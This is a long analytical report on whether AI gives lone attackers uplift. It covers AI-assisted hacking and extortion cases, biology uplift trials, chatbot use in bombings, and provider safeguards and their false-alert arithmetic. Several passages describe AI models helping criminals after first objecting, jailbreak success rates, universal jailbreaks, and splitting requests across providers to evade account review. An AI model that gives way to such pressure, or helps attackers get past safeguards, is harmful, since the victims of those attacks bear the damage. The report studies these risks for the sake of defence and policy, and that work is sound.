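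The man had studied arts and sports and told investigators that he learned hacking from YouTube and blogs. But he had also worked at a security company from 2019 to 2022, carrying out mock attacks on its clients. For most of the 13 months he ran ordinary scanning tools by hand. At the end of August 2026 he began using ARTEX with an AI coding agent. 何 (2026) reports in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* that he then got into 60 companies in 44 days.

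That leaves about 30 victims for the previous year. He went from roughly one break-in every twelve days to more than one a day, about a sixteenfold increase. Some of the increase may have come from his decision to stop choosing targets and go after whoever was vulnerable. But the police arrested five of his accomplices between July and September, so his fastest period overlapped with the break-up of his team. Losing them wouldn't have slowed the hacking much if they mainly handled the extortion. His case is still the closest thing here to a before-and-after comparison of the same person.

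He made almost nothing from it. An agent can copy a company's files overnight but can't easily make the company pay for them. The group demanded 360 million won from 38 organisations, or $272,000 by the conversion in The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). Only one organisation paid anything, 300,000 won (about $230). The bank attacker seems to have had a similar problem, since they asked a chatbot where to find a buyer.

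CrowdStrike inferred that the bank attacker speaks Chinese partly because ARTEX is a Chinese tool. The Seoul case also weakens that inference, because a hacker in Seoul was using the same tool in the same weeks. The Chinese-language prompts on the bank attacker's server are better evidence.

### Three earlier cases

Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. They used Claude to help choose which files to take, work out what each victim could afford and write the ransom notes. They also gave Claude written instructions on their preferred methods, which a complete beginner couldn't have done. Anthropic noticed the activity on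 its own service and closed the accounts, but did not name anyone involved.

In February 2026 the Israeli start-up Gambit Security reported that someone had used Claude to break into Mexican government systems over about a month, starting in December 2025. Gambit said the attacker stole 150 gigabytes, including data tied to 195 million taxpayer records. It had found the attacker's conversations with Claude, which first objected and later helped. The attacker also consulted ChatGPT, but OpenAI said its models had refused. Several of the Mexican government bodies denied that anyone had broken in, so the size of the breach is less certain than in the Korean cases, where the banks reported the losses.

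Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, described the third case in the same month. A Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate network firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The firewalls had weak passwords and no second check at login. Moses rated the attacker's skills as limited. The attacker used at least two commercial AI models to plan the work and write the code, and left the plans on a publicly accessible server. When a victim had better defences, the attacker mostly failed and moved on to an easier target.

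### Would they have succeeded without AI?

The Seoul hacker had stolen data from about 30 organisations before he started using ARTEX, so he would have stolen data without it. Many other people could have used older tools to guess weak firewall passwords, though Moses thought the same number of break-ins would once have required a larger and more skilled team. The 2025 extortionist apparently already knew the methods and mostly saved labour by using AI.

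The one clearer example of AI supplying a missing skill also comes from the August 2025 report. A person sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) for $400 to $1,200 a copy, and Anthropic judged that the seller couldn't have built the working parts without Claude. Anthropic was judging a product for sale, though, not a successful attack.

South Korean officials have drawn a stronger conclusion. President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now lets people without specialised skills hack with ease, and the Seoul police said that it is lowering the barrier to entry. Neither case is strong evidence for this. The man the police caught had three years of paid experience in breaking into networks. Nobody knows what training the bank attacker had, and the request for a security researcher's CV could have come from a professional or from somebody who hoped to pass for one.

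There is much better evidence that AI increases the number of targets one person can attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 2% chance of getting into any given company. If they have time to try 30 companies, they should expect 0.6 successes on average, and will more likely than not get into none. If an agent lets them try 600, they should expect 12, even though their chance against each company is still 2%. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike made the same point about the banks, telling reporters that AI lets one person go after many organisations in a very short time.

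This makes careless victims more likely targets than important ones. In Korea, the head of the Financial Services Commission, Lee Eog-won, admitted to parliament that the official response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". The FortiGate attacker depended on weak passwords. A well-defended company is probably not in much more danger from this sort of attacker than before, but a golf course with an old website is in much more danger because it's now worth attacking.

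State-backed groups have also used ARTEX. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that a group aligned with the Chinese government has used it against hundreds of organisations since September. Most attempts failed, but in several cases the group went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, some of them state-backed, that have used the tool to "accelerate their existing workflows". The Seoul hacker appears to have used it in the same way.

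The state group and the individuals differed more in what they did once inside. The state group gathered credentials and used its access to reach further into its victims' systems. It also attacked ConnectWise, whose software other firms use to manage their computers, so a compromise there can spread to those firms. Both Korean attackers took files and looked for money. This difference reflects patience and purpose as well as skill, and a lone attacker with a political motive might behave more like the state group.

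### What an expert did with a stronger model

None of these criminals is known to have discovered a new kind of attack. The best evidence of what one capable person might do with a frontier-level model comes from lawful research, the project described earlier in which one researcher and Claude Mythos Preview broke the HAWK signature scheme. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack in July 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

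The attack in effect halved the strength of HAWK's keys, which reduces the work of breaking them by far more than half. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and every extra bit doubles the work. Cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore reduces the work from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64, a factor of 18 billion billion.

Expert reviewers had missed this weakness and the researcher wasn't a specialist in the field, so the model did more than speed up work the researcher already knew how to do. This is much stronger evidence of uplift than anything in the criminal cases.

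The same pair might still have been unable to rob a bank. An intruder has to work on a live system whose owner may notice and shut them out, whereas a researcher can test a mathematical attack as often as necessary with nobody trying to stop them. The researcher also had legitimate access to a model that Anthropic didn't offer to the general public, and an unusually large budget.

The budget is the smaller obstacle, since a single ransom at the top of the 2025 extortionist's range would have covered the HAWK project's $100,000 bill five times over. A criminal who found a comparable flaw in a scheme that people use would have good reason to keep it secret. The publicly known AI-assisted crimes are mainly quick thefts from poorly defended organisations, but those are also the crimes most likely to become public.

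### How far to trust the reports

Most of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. CrowdStrike and Microsoft sell protection against the attacks they describe, Amazon sells security services and access to AI models, and Gambit was a young firm that needed publicity. All of them benefit if readers believe AI has made hacking more dangerous. Anthropic has mixed incentives, because reports of misuse are bad publicity for Claude but make the company look vigilant. It can also see only the misuse of its own models, and it chooses which cases to publish.

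The basic facts of the Korean cases don't depend on the vendors, since banks reported their own losses, the police made arrests, and lawmakers questioned the regulator in public. But the account of which tools the attacker used and how much the AI did, which matters most here, depends on CrowdStrike. A log of an agent's commands shows that the agent ran them, but not how long the person would have taken to do the same by hand.

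The known cases probably also make the typical AI-assisted criminal look less competent than they are. CrowdStrike, Gambit and Amazon all got their findings from AI sessions or plans that somebody had left where outsiders could read them. A more careful attacker wouldn't have left them exposed, and investigators might never have learned that AI was involved.

Many victims also don't report thefts. Of the roughly 90 organisations in the Seoul case, 15 had reported the theft when the police announced the arrests. The police know about the other 75 or so only because they caught the hacker and went through his records. If that proportion is at all typical, official counts miss most thefts of this kind. Failed attempts are even harder to count, so nobody can estimate an individual's chance of success from the cases in the news.

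The use of the same tool in two attacks is weak evidence that the same attacker was behind both. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker, which the company calls Storm-3358, that began using ARTEX against financial firms in October. The timing and the choice of victims roughly fit the Korean bank attacks. But anyone could download ARTEX until early October, when its developer stopped releasing it publicly, according to The Straits Times's *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026), and people who already had a copy could keep using it.

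### Why attackers still exploit so few known flaws

The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and credits AI with most of the rise. Yet the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), from the French technology site Clubic. That steady share seems to be evidence against the idea that AI has transformed hacking.

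If the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stays the same while the total doubles, the number exploited also doubles. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded so far in 2026, against fewer than 700 of those from 2025. The steady share is therefore compatible with much more hacking, but it rules out attackers having become able to use a much larger fraction of the flaws researchers find.

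There are several likely reasons for that. Many of the flaws AI finds are probably in obscure programs or give an intruder nothing useful. An attacker also needs only one way in, and a few reliable flaws in popular software will open more networks than thousands of ones that are hard to exploit. The number may also rise later, because it can take months to notice that criminals are using a flaw.

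The statistic also leaves out much of what happened in the cases above, because the public lists cover flaws in products that many customers share. They don't normally include a mistake in one company's own website, which an agent can look for at hundreds of firms in turn. They also don't include weak passwords, which were all the FortiGate attacker needed. A lone attacker could therefore break into many organisations without changing the 1.4% figure.

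### Beyond reach, or not yet caught?

The Seoul hacker lived in the country he was attacking, within reach of its police, who found him by ordinary means after a victim complained in June. They arrested his accomplices one at a time, found a man in his twenties who had been giving instructions over the messaging service Telegram, and then identified the ringleader from the hacking records. They arrested the ringleader on 15 October. His accomplices made him easier to catch, and a hacker who had used AI agents from the beginning might have needed fewer accomplices.

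The investigation led to an arrest about four months after the complaint, but all 60 of the AI-assisted break-ins happened within that time. The threat of prison evidently didn't deter the attacker, although he could see his accomplices being arrested. Perhaps he thought he wouldn't be caught, or perhaps he thought each new victim would add little to the sentence he already expected.

If the bank attacker lives in Guangdong, only the Chinese police could arrest them. Chinese law doesn't allow the government to extradite its own citizens, so punishment would depend on a prosecution in China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposes hacking and that the ministry wasn't familiar with the case, but didn't say whether China would act. Seoul can't request an arrest until someone identifies the attacker.

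The obstacle with the other three was that the companies hadn't publicly identified them when they published their reports. These were the 2025 extortionist, the person behind the Mexican break-ins and the FortiGate attacker. The FortiGate attacker spoke Russian, and Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, but a Russian speaker could also live in Germany or Kazakhstan. Nobody has shown that in any of the five cases a government knew who the attacker was and chose to shelter them.

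## Could AI enable one person to cause mass casualties?

Unlike hacking a company, killing many people takes physical work, which a language model can't do. A few individuals have done it without AI. One man killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011 using ordinary weapons, and another killed 86 in Nice in July 2016 using a vehicle. AI could make such attacks more common by helping people who would otherwise fail. It could also help one person kill thousands, which would probably take a biological or chemical weapon. Most of the research is about this second risk.

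### What a mass killer would need

Someone who wants to use a biological or chemical weapon needs to know what to make and how, and needs materials and equipment, the hands-on skill to make it, and a way to deliver it to the victims. A model is most useful for the knowledge. It can also help plan purchases and delivery, but it can't supply the goods or do the physical work of delivery. Sellers may also refuse orders, for instance after screening requests for DNA.

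Hands-on skill is harder to classify. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and struggle to put into words, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. A model can describe a technique and comment on a photograph, but the person still has to carry out the technique.

Help with knowledge alone could still raise the risk. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of meeting each of the four requirements, and so a 0.16% chance of meeting them all. If a model raises the chance for knowledge to 80% and changes nothing else, the overall chance rises to 0.64%. With the 120 determined attackers imagined earlier, the chance of at least one success in a year rises from 17% to 54%. But if the attacker can't get some essential material, the overall chance stays at zero however good the advice is. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the requirements as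 independent, when in reality a skilled person is likely to do well on several at once.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether large language models (LLMs) help with hands-on work. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet only.

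The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to work out the method themselves. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could do rather than what a provider would allow. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

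Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models gave no detectable help on this measure, but so few people succeeded that the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

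Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Both groups did worse than that, and worse than nearly anyone else had expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). The respondents' forecasts came to 12% without models and 27% with them.

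The models did seem to help with parts of it. Of the people with models, 69% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the four main tasks, a larger share of people with models than without reached the step. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it does make a very large benefit from the 2025 models unlikely.

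People with access to AI models and people without it both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, those with access came to think less of the models, while those without it became more confident that a model would have helped.

### Novices do much better on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested written and coding work instead. (This Zhang is not the author of the threat-actor taxonomy.) The researchers came from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of difficult biology questions, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between using models and using only web search. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one task each under one of the two conditions.

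Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times. The study reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change when read as a ratio of scores. The gain is large, but novices with a model still usually got the answer wrong.

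Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four question sets where experts' scores were available. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may favor the novices. Participants also knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

The models may have helped mainly by finding and explaining scientific papers. On a long virology task, people with models scored 0.53 and people without them scored 0.58, which is no real difference. The researchers had given both groups the main paper on the subject, which would have removed most of the advantage if this was how the models usually helped. The result isn't strong evidence, because the task had other problems, including a missing part of the instructions and some refusals by the models.

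### Why laboratory work is different

Unlike answering a biology question, running an experiment takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin it. A novice who gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 80% of the time will complete the whole procedure 11% of the time. If they get each step right 90% of the time, they will complete it 35% of the time. The small improvements in the Active Site trial could therefore be an early sign of a larger effect, if models keep improving.

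Novices also struggle to recognise bad advice. In the trial, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and supplies for one of the core tasks. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. An experienced biologist would have caught more of these errors.

Another possibility is that the participants used the models badly. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture, although one can help a model identify what has gone wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often outperformed novices using them. But Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users, so more use wouldn't necessarily have helped.

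The laboratory trial was also easier than a real attack in important ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available supplies, and they didn't have to buy anything suspicious, hide what they were doing, or use the product of one task in the next. In an essay for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, a member of the trial team accepts that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world.

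### What newer models have overtaken

Both studies used models from 2025. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory problems, the scores of leading models working alone rose from about 44% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. In the table, the novice and expert scores come from the study by Zhang and colleagues, and the score for OpenAI's o3 model comes from the 2025 paper by Götting and colleagues that introduced the test. The last row comes from Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a company's report on a new model's abilities and safety) for Mythos 5.

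| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with web search, 2025 | 5% |
| Experts without AI | 22% |
| Novices with models, 2025 | 28% |
| o3 alone, 2025 | 44% |
| Mythos 5 alone, 2026 | 56% |

A novice who copied Mythos 5's answers would score twice as high as the novices who used models in 2025. Copying o3's answers would already have achieved more than half of that gain in 2025. The wrong DNA sequences in the laboratory trial may also be less of a problem now. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models match or exceed human experts on a set of tasks that need both biology and software skills.

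*ABC-Bench* also reports an experiment in which o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot that successfully joined pieces of DNA. Robots could eventually do much of the work the novices failed at. But the experiment covered only one routine procedure, and somebody still has to own the robot, load it and supply the materials.

No published trial has repeated the Active Site experiment with 2026 models. The experiment's main result still holds for 2025, but it is weak evidence about what a novice could do today.

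### The companies' own trials

AI companies mostly test whether a model improves a plan on paper. In January 2024 OpenAI reported a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Adding GPT-4 to internet access raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

By 2026, AI was clearly helping trained people with virology planning. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on a virology planning task, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

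In Anthropic's June trial of Mythos 5, five teams of three non-experts planned catastrophic attacks with the model's help. They rated that help as moderate to high for most parts of the planning, and lowest for getting materials and producing the weapon. Every plan had at least one critical gap. These self-ratings are weaker evidence than scores compared with a control group's.

The strongest sign that AI helps skilled people came from a peaceful exercise in the same system card. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using language models and designed ways to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but the teams finished in 16 hours. When Anthropic repeated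 the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, the teams with specialists did slightly better, although the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

Anthropic assumes that Mythos 5.1 can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It calls this assumption cautious because it isn't certain the model has that ability. It also concludes that the model can't replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic goes further in explaining its safeguards for the related Fable 5 model, writing that the model's abilities could give a malicious person help they couldn't find anywhere else.

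These judgements come from the company that sells the models, and some depend on very few people. Three chemists rated Mythos 5.1, for example. Two found it about as useful as a knowledgeable colleague, and the third gave it zero.

Mythos 5.1's errors included quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Testers who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while those who didn't carried them into their plans. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly argues that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The radicalised microbiology student described earlier is therefore a greater worry than a beginner with the same model.

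Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how much help novices got in writing a dangerous plan from the company's Beam model and from Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. Beam helped less, which supports the claim that releasing it adds little danger. But comparing the two models can't show how much more either one helps than a web search.

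### What limited skilled attackers in the past

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from.

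If the FBI was right, Ivins already had the knowledge, material and skill, and a language model would have added little. Few people died, partly because of how the anthrax reached them. The sender may not have wanted a massacre, since some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin. The case therefore doesn't rule out a skilled person working alone killing more people. It also shows how hard such a person is to catch, because the FBI took almost seven years to settle on Ivins even though he worked at an obvious place to look.

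Aum Shinrikyo had far more people and money than a lone attacker would. The cult had many scientists and engineers but only limited success with its weapons, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. The cult's attempts at biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. Its nerve gas did kill people, but the cult rushed the Tokyo attack because it expected a police raid, and it used a poor-quality gas and a crude method of release.

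A good adviser might have pointed out some of those mistakes. Aum's scientists were also trained, and trained users seem to get the most from current models, so the group's failure is less reassuring than it used to be. But a model couldn't have given them more time before the police arrived, or experience with a weapon they had hardly been able to practise using.

### Chatbots in recent bombings

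On 1 January 2025, a US Army special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven people and killed nobody else. Law enforcement described the attack as the first known case of somebody using ChatGPT to build an explosive device, according to *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), a Breaking Defense opinion piece by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

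The evidence the police made public was a record of the man's questions to ChatGPT, including some about explosives. OpenAI replied that the model had given information already available on the internet, along with warnings. The record proves that he consulted a chatbot while preparing the attack, but not that he would have failed without one. He was also a special-forces soldier, so his case is weak evidence of how much a chatbot would help a beginner.

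The evidence from Palm Springs is similar. In May 2025 a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic there, killing himself and injuring four people. The FBI said that records from an AI chat application, which it didn't name, showed him researching explosives. It also accused another man of supplying him with a large amount of chemicals. That man died in custody before trial, so no court tested the account. If the FBI's account is accurate, the bomber got information from a chatbot but still relied on an accomplice for materials.

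CSIS cites a third case, a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. India's National Investigation Agency alleges in a charge sheet that the main suspect, who had links to a branch of al-Qaeda, learned about explosives from both YouTube and ChatGPT. The allegation does not establish how much each source contributed. Brobst adds the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, whose perpetrator allegedly consulted ChatGPT.

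These cases show that attackers use chatbots as they use search engines, but not that a chatbot made any of the attacks possible or more deadly.

### Do attackers need better weapons or better advice?

In their CSIS paper, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian doubt that AI will lead many terrorists to exotic weapons. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade because they are cheap and effective. A failed experiment with an exotic weapon wastes money and may lead the police to the whole group. Most terrorists also want to keep the approval of their supporters, whom an epidemic could kill too.

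This argument is stronger for organisations than for individuals, because someone acting alone has no network to expose and may have no supporters to lose. Byman and Subrahmanian accept that the bigger danger comes from cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death for its own sake. Their point about reliability also depends on which weapons are reliable now. If models and laboratory robots made an unusual weapon much easier to produce, a cautious attacker would have less reason to avoid it.

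Brobst agrees that conventional attacks are the more likely danger but is more worried about them. Many plots fail because of poor logistics and technical incompetence, and AI could help plotters with both. Suppose 80 out of every 100 plots fail, and half of those failures come from mistakes a model would have caught. Fixing those mistakes would triple the number of successful attacks from 20 to 60, even if the number of terrorists stayed the same.

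To show what better information could do, Brobst compares the Boston Marathon bombing with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, and the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, with the 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130. He attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics, but this understates the role of manpower and training. The Paris attackers were a trained team backed by the Islamic State, while the San Bernardino attackers were a married couple. The Oklahoma City bombers had military training and had gathered materials for months. A chatbot could have improved the weaker attackers' plans, but it couldn't have provided a dozen accomplices or years of practice.

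Byman and Subrahmanian make the related objection that many attacks fail because the attacker panics or has never done anything similar, and AI can't remove the stress. They expect low-level attackers to become modestly more competent, rather than a wave of sophisticated attacks. That forecast fits the bombings and the laboratory trial better than Brobst's, although a modest rise in competence could still mean many more deaths in countries where attacks are already frequent.

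### One person now, and what would change the answer

A novice with a current model is still unlikely to make a weapon that could kill thousands. The novice would have better plans than a web search could provide, but would probably fail to get the materials, do the laboratory work or notice the model's mistakes. The evidence is less reassuring about people with scientific training and access to a laboratory. Models clearly improve their written work, but nobody seems to have published a trial of how much models improve their experiments. One person could kill dozens with guns, vehicles or explosives before chatbots existed, and AI may increase the number of people who do so.

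A repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models would be the most useful new evidence. METR's essay gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would now be easier to interpret. With that gain, about 16 of 76 novices would succeed instead of five. If a larger trial with the newest models again found no difference, that would be a good reason to worry less about novices. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. AI companies released four frontier models while it was under way, so even a prompt repeat would test models that were no longer the best.

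We would learn more about the most likely attackers from a trial of people with one or two years of laboratory experience. Such people can already complete some of the steps that stopped the novices, so the same amount of help might take them much further. METR's essay urges researchers to start designing such trials now, and Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models. Evidence that a robot could carry out a whole procedure under a model's direction would matter even more, because the need for hands-on skill would then protect the public much less.

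For conventional attacks, the most informative evidence would be a case in which someone tried and failed to build a weapon, consulted a model, and then succeeded. Chat records could show that sequence if the attacker used a hosted model and the provider kept the records.

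## What can a model provider see and stop?

The provider of a hosted model can read what its customers ask, so it may learn of a plan before the police do. But it can't see what customers do offline, and it has to find a few dangerous people among hundreds of millions of harmless ones.

### The path of a dangerous request

Suppose a man with a grudge against his former employer asks a hosted model to help him plan an attack on the office. The first obstacle is the model's training. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the company trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions, tactics and planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still discussing violence for factual or historical reasons. A request this blunt will normally fail, but if the man poses as a novelist or a security consultant, his request looks like thousands of honest ones. Training also can't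 guarantee a refusal. Rescorla points out that nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to a new input, and that many models respond differently when given the same input again.

Safety classifiers check the request and the answer separately from the model, so the man has to get past them even if he has persuaded the model to help. A provider can add a classifier without retraining the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Classifiers work best on subjects that few people have an innocent reason to ask about, such as making a nerve agent. They are much less useful against a plan that relies on ordinary information. A caterer, for example, might also ask about the office's opening hours, its floor plan and the date of the staff party.

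A provider can put the parts back together by reviewing the whole account. Suppose the plan depends on four questions, and one user in a hundred has an innocent reason to ask any given one of them. If those reasons are unrelated, only one user in 100 million would innocently ask all four, so the combination is a strong warning. Now suppose the man asks one company two of the questions and another company the other two. Each company sees a pair that one user in 10,000 would ask innocently. On a service with 100 million users, that is 10,000 people instead of one. The real difference would be smaller, since a caterer who asks one of these questions may well ask the others. But splitting the work still clearly helps the man, and the South Korean bank attacker did use models from several developers, though not necessarily for this reason.

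Human reviewers come next. At OpenAI, trained staff read flagged conversations in context and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the alert, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. People are better than filters at telling a bad joke from a threat, but they are slow and few. They may also discover misuse late, as Anthropic did with the extortionist of 2025.

A ban cuts the man off from one company's models. OpenAI also tries to close a banned user's other accounts and block new ones, and it hears appeals from people who think it has made a mistake. After the ban, the man still has his grudge, and he knows that somebody has noticed him. The ban also ends the conversation in which he was revealing his plans, and the provider can then affect what he does next only by warning other companies or the police.

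### How hard are the safeguards to defeat?

In January 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 prompts designed to get round its safeguards. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%, while blocking only an additional 0.4% or so of ordinary requests. Anthropic then invited the public to try to get past the classifiers, and 339 people took part. Four got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them using a single jailbreak that worked on every question.

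The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, reported later that year that it had found such universal jailbreaks in every system it examined. But they were getting harder to find. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

Companies have since replaced the models behind these results, and attackers have improved too. In July 2026 Rescorla still concluded that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users", partly because such users can use open-weight models instead. The safeguards work better against people with little skill or patience, who probably include many of those most likely to commit a violent crime.

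Protection also varies by subject. In April 2026 a reporter for Mother Jones (2026) opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to plan a mass shooting. Over about 20 minutes, the chatbot resisted at first, gave way under pressure, and later stopped cooperating again. One reporter's test can't establish how often this happens, but it suggests that the defences around ordinary violence were weaker than those around biological weapons, which took the institute's experts hours to get past. Companies have some reason for the difference, because far more people have innocent questions about guns than about pathogens.

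A low failure rate can also be misleading, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 4.4% chance of working, independently of the others, a person who makes 16 attempts will more likely than not succeed at least once. But those attempts also leave a trail for reviewers to find. The classifiers and the account review therefore complement each other, because the classifiers make an attacker try repeatedly and reviewers look for people who do.

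### Why most alerts are false

Finding those people is difficult because they are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 100 million conversations are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would produce 95 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand would be real.

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert, reviewing them all takes more than 8,300 hours. If the conversations came from one day's traffic, the provider would need about a thousand full-time reviewers.

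A second screening stage makes human review manageable. Suppose a slower and more expensive model rereads each flagged conversation and keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. Reviewers then have about 1,090 conversations to read, which takes about 90 hours. Suppose they keep 80% of the remaining true alerts and 2% of the remaining false ones.

| After which stage | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share that are true |
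|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 95 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Second model | about 86 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Human reviewers | about 68 | about 20 | 77% |

The improvement comes with more missed cases, as 32 of the 100 malicious conversations now escape detection. The example also overstates the improvement, because it assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently. Both models may well wrongly flag a chapter of a violent thriller, since they read the same text. A second stage helps more if it has different information, such as the rest of the account's history.

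How many false alerts a provider can accept depends on how it responds to them. Refusing 100,000 harmless requests out of 100 million would annoy some people but go mostly unnoticed, whereas sending the police to 100,000 harmless people would be intolerable. The same classifier can therefore be accurate enough for blocking answers but not nearly accurate enough for reporting users.

Even the 77% in the last row overstates how many of these people are dangerous. It is the share of conversations in which the user intends harm at the time of writing, and many such users never go on to do harm.

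### Customers the provider sees less of

The later stages work only if the provider keeps data to review. Under a contract that forbids this, a classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but nobody can compare it with other requests a week later. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want such contracts. The provider usually knows which organisation it is dealing with, but it knows much less about the organisation's individual employees.

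Resellers and shared accounts leave plenty of records, but reviewers can easily misread them because many people's requests are mixed together. Reviewers may miss one person's dangerous series of questions among other users' harmless ones, or suspect an innocent account holder because of what someone else asked.

### Warning other companies

Companies could close some of these gaps by telling one another what they find. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had together identified and closed accounts belonging to five state-backed hacking groups. Microsoft already tracked these groups through its security business, so it could recognise activity that OpenAI alone might not have.

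Companies can share information most easily about content that is identical wherever it appears. Social media companies have long exchanged hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known terrorist or child-abuse images, so that one company can recognise a file that another has removed. OpenAI also uses hash-matching, but the method doesn't help much with conversations, because two people planning the same crime will use different words. A newly discovered jailbreak is more useful to share, since a provider can test its own safeguards against it without learning anything about the person who found it.

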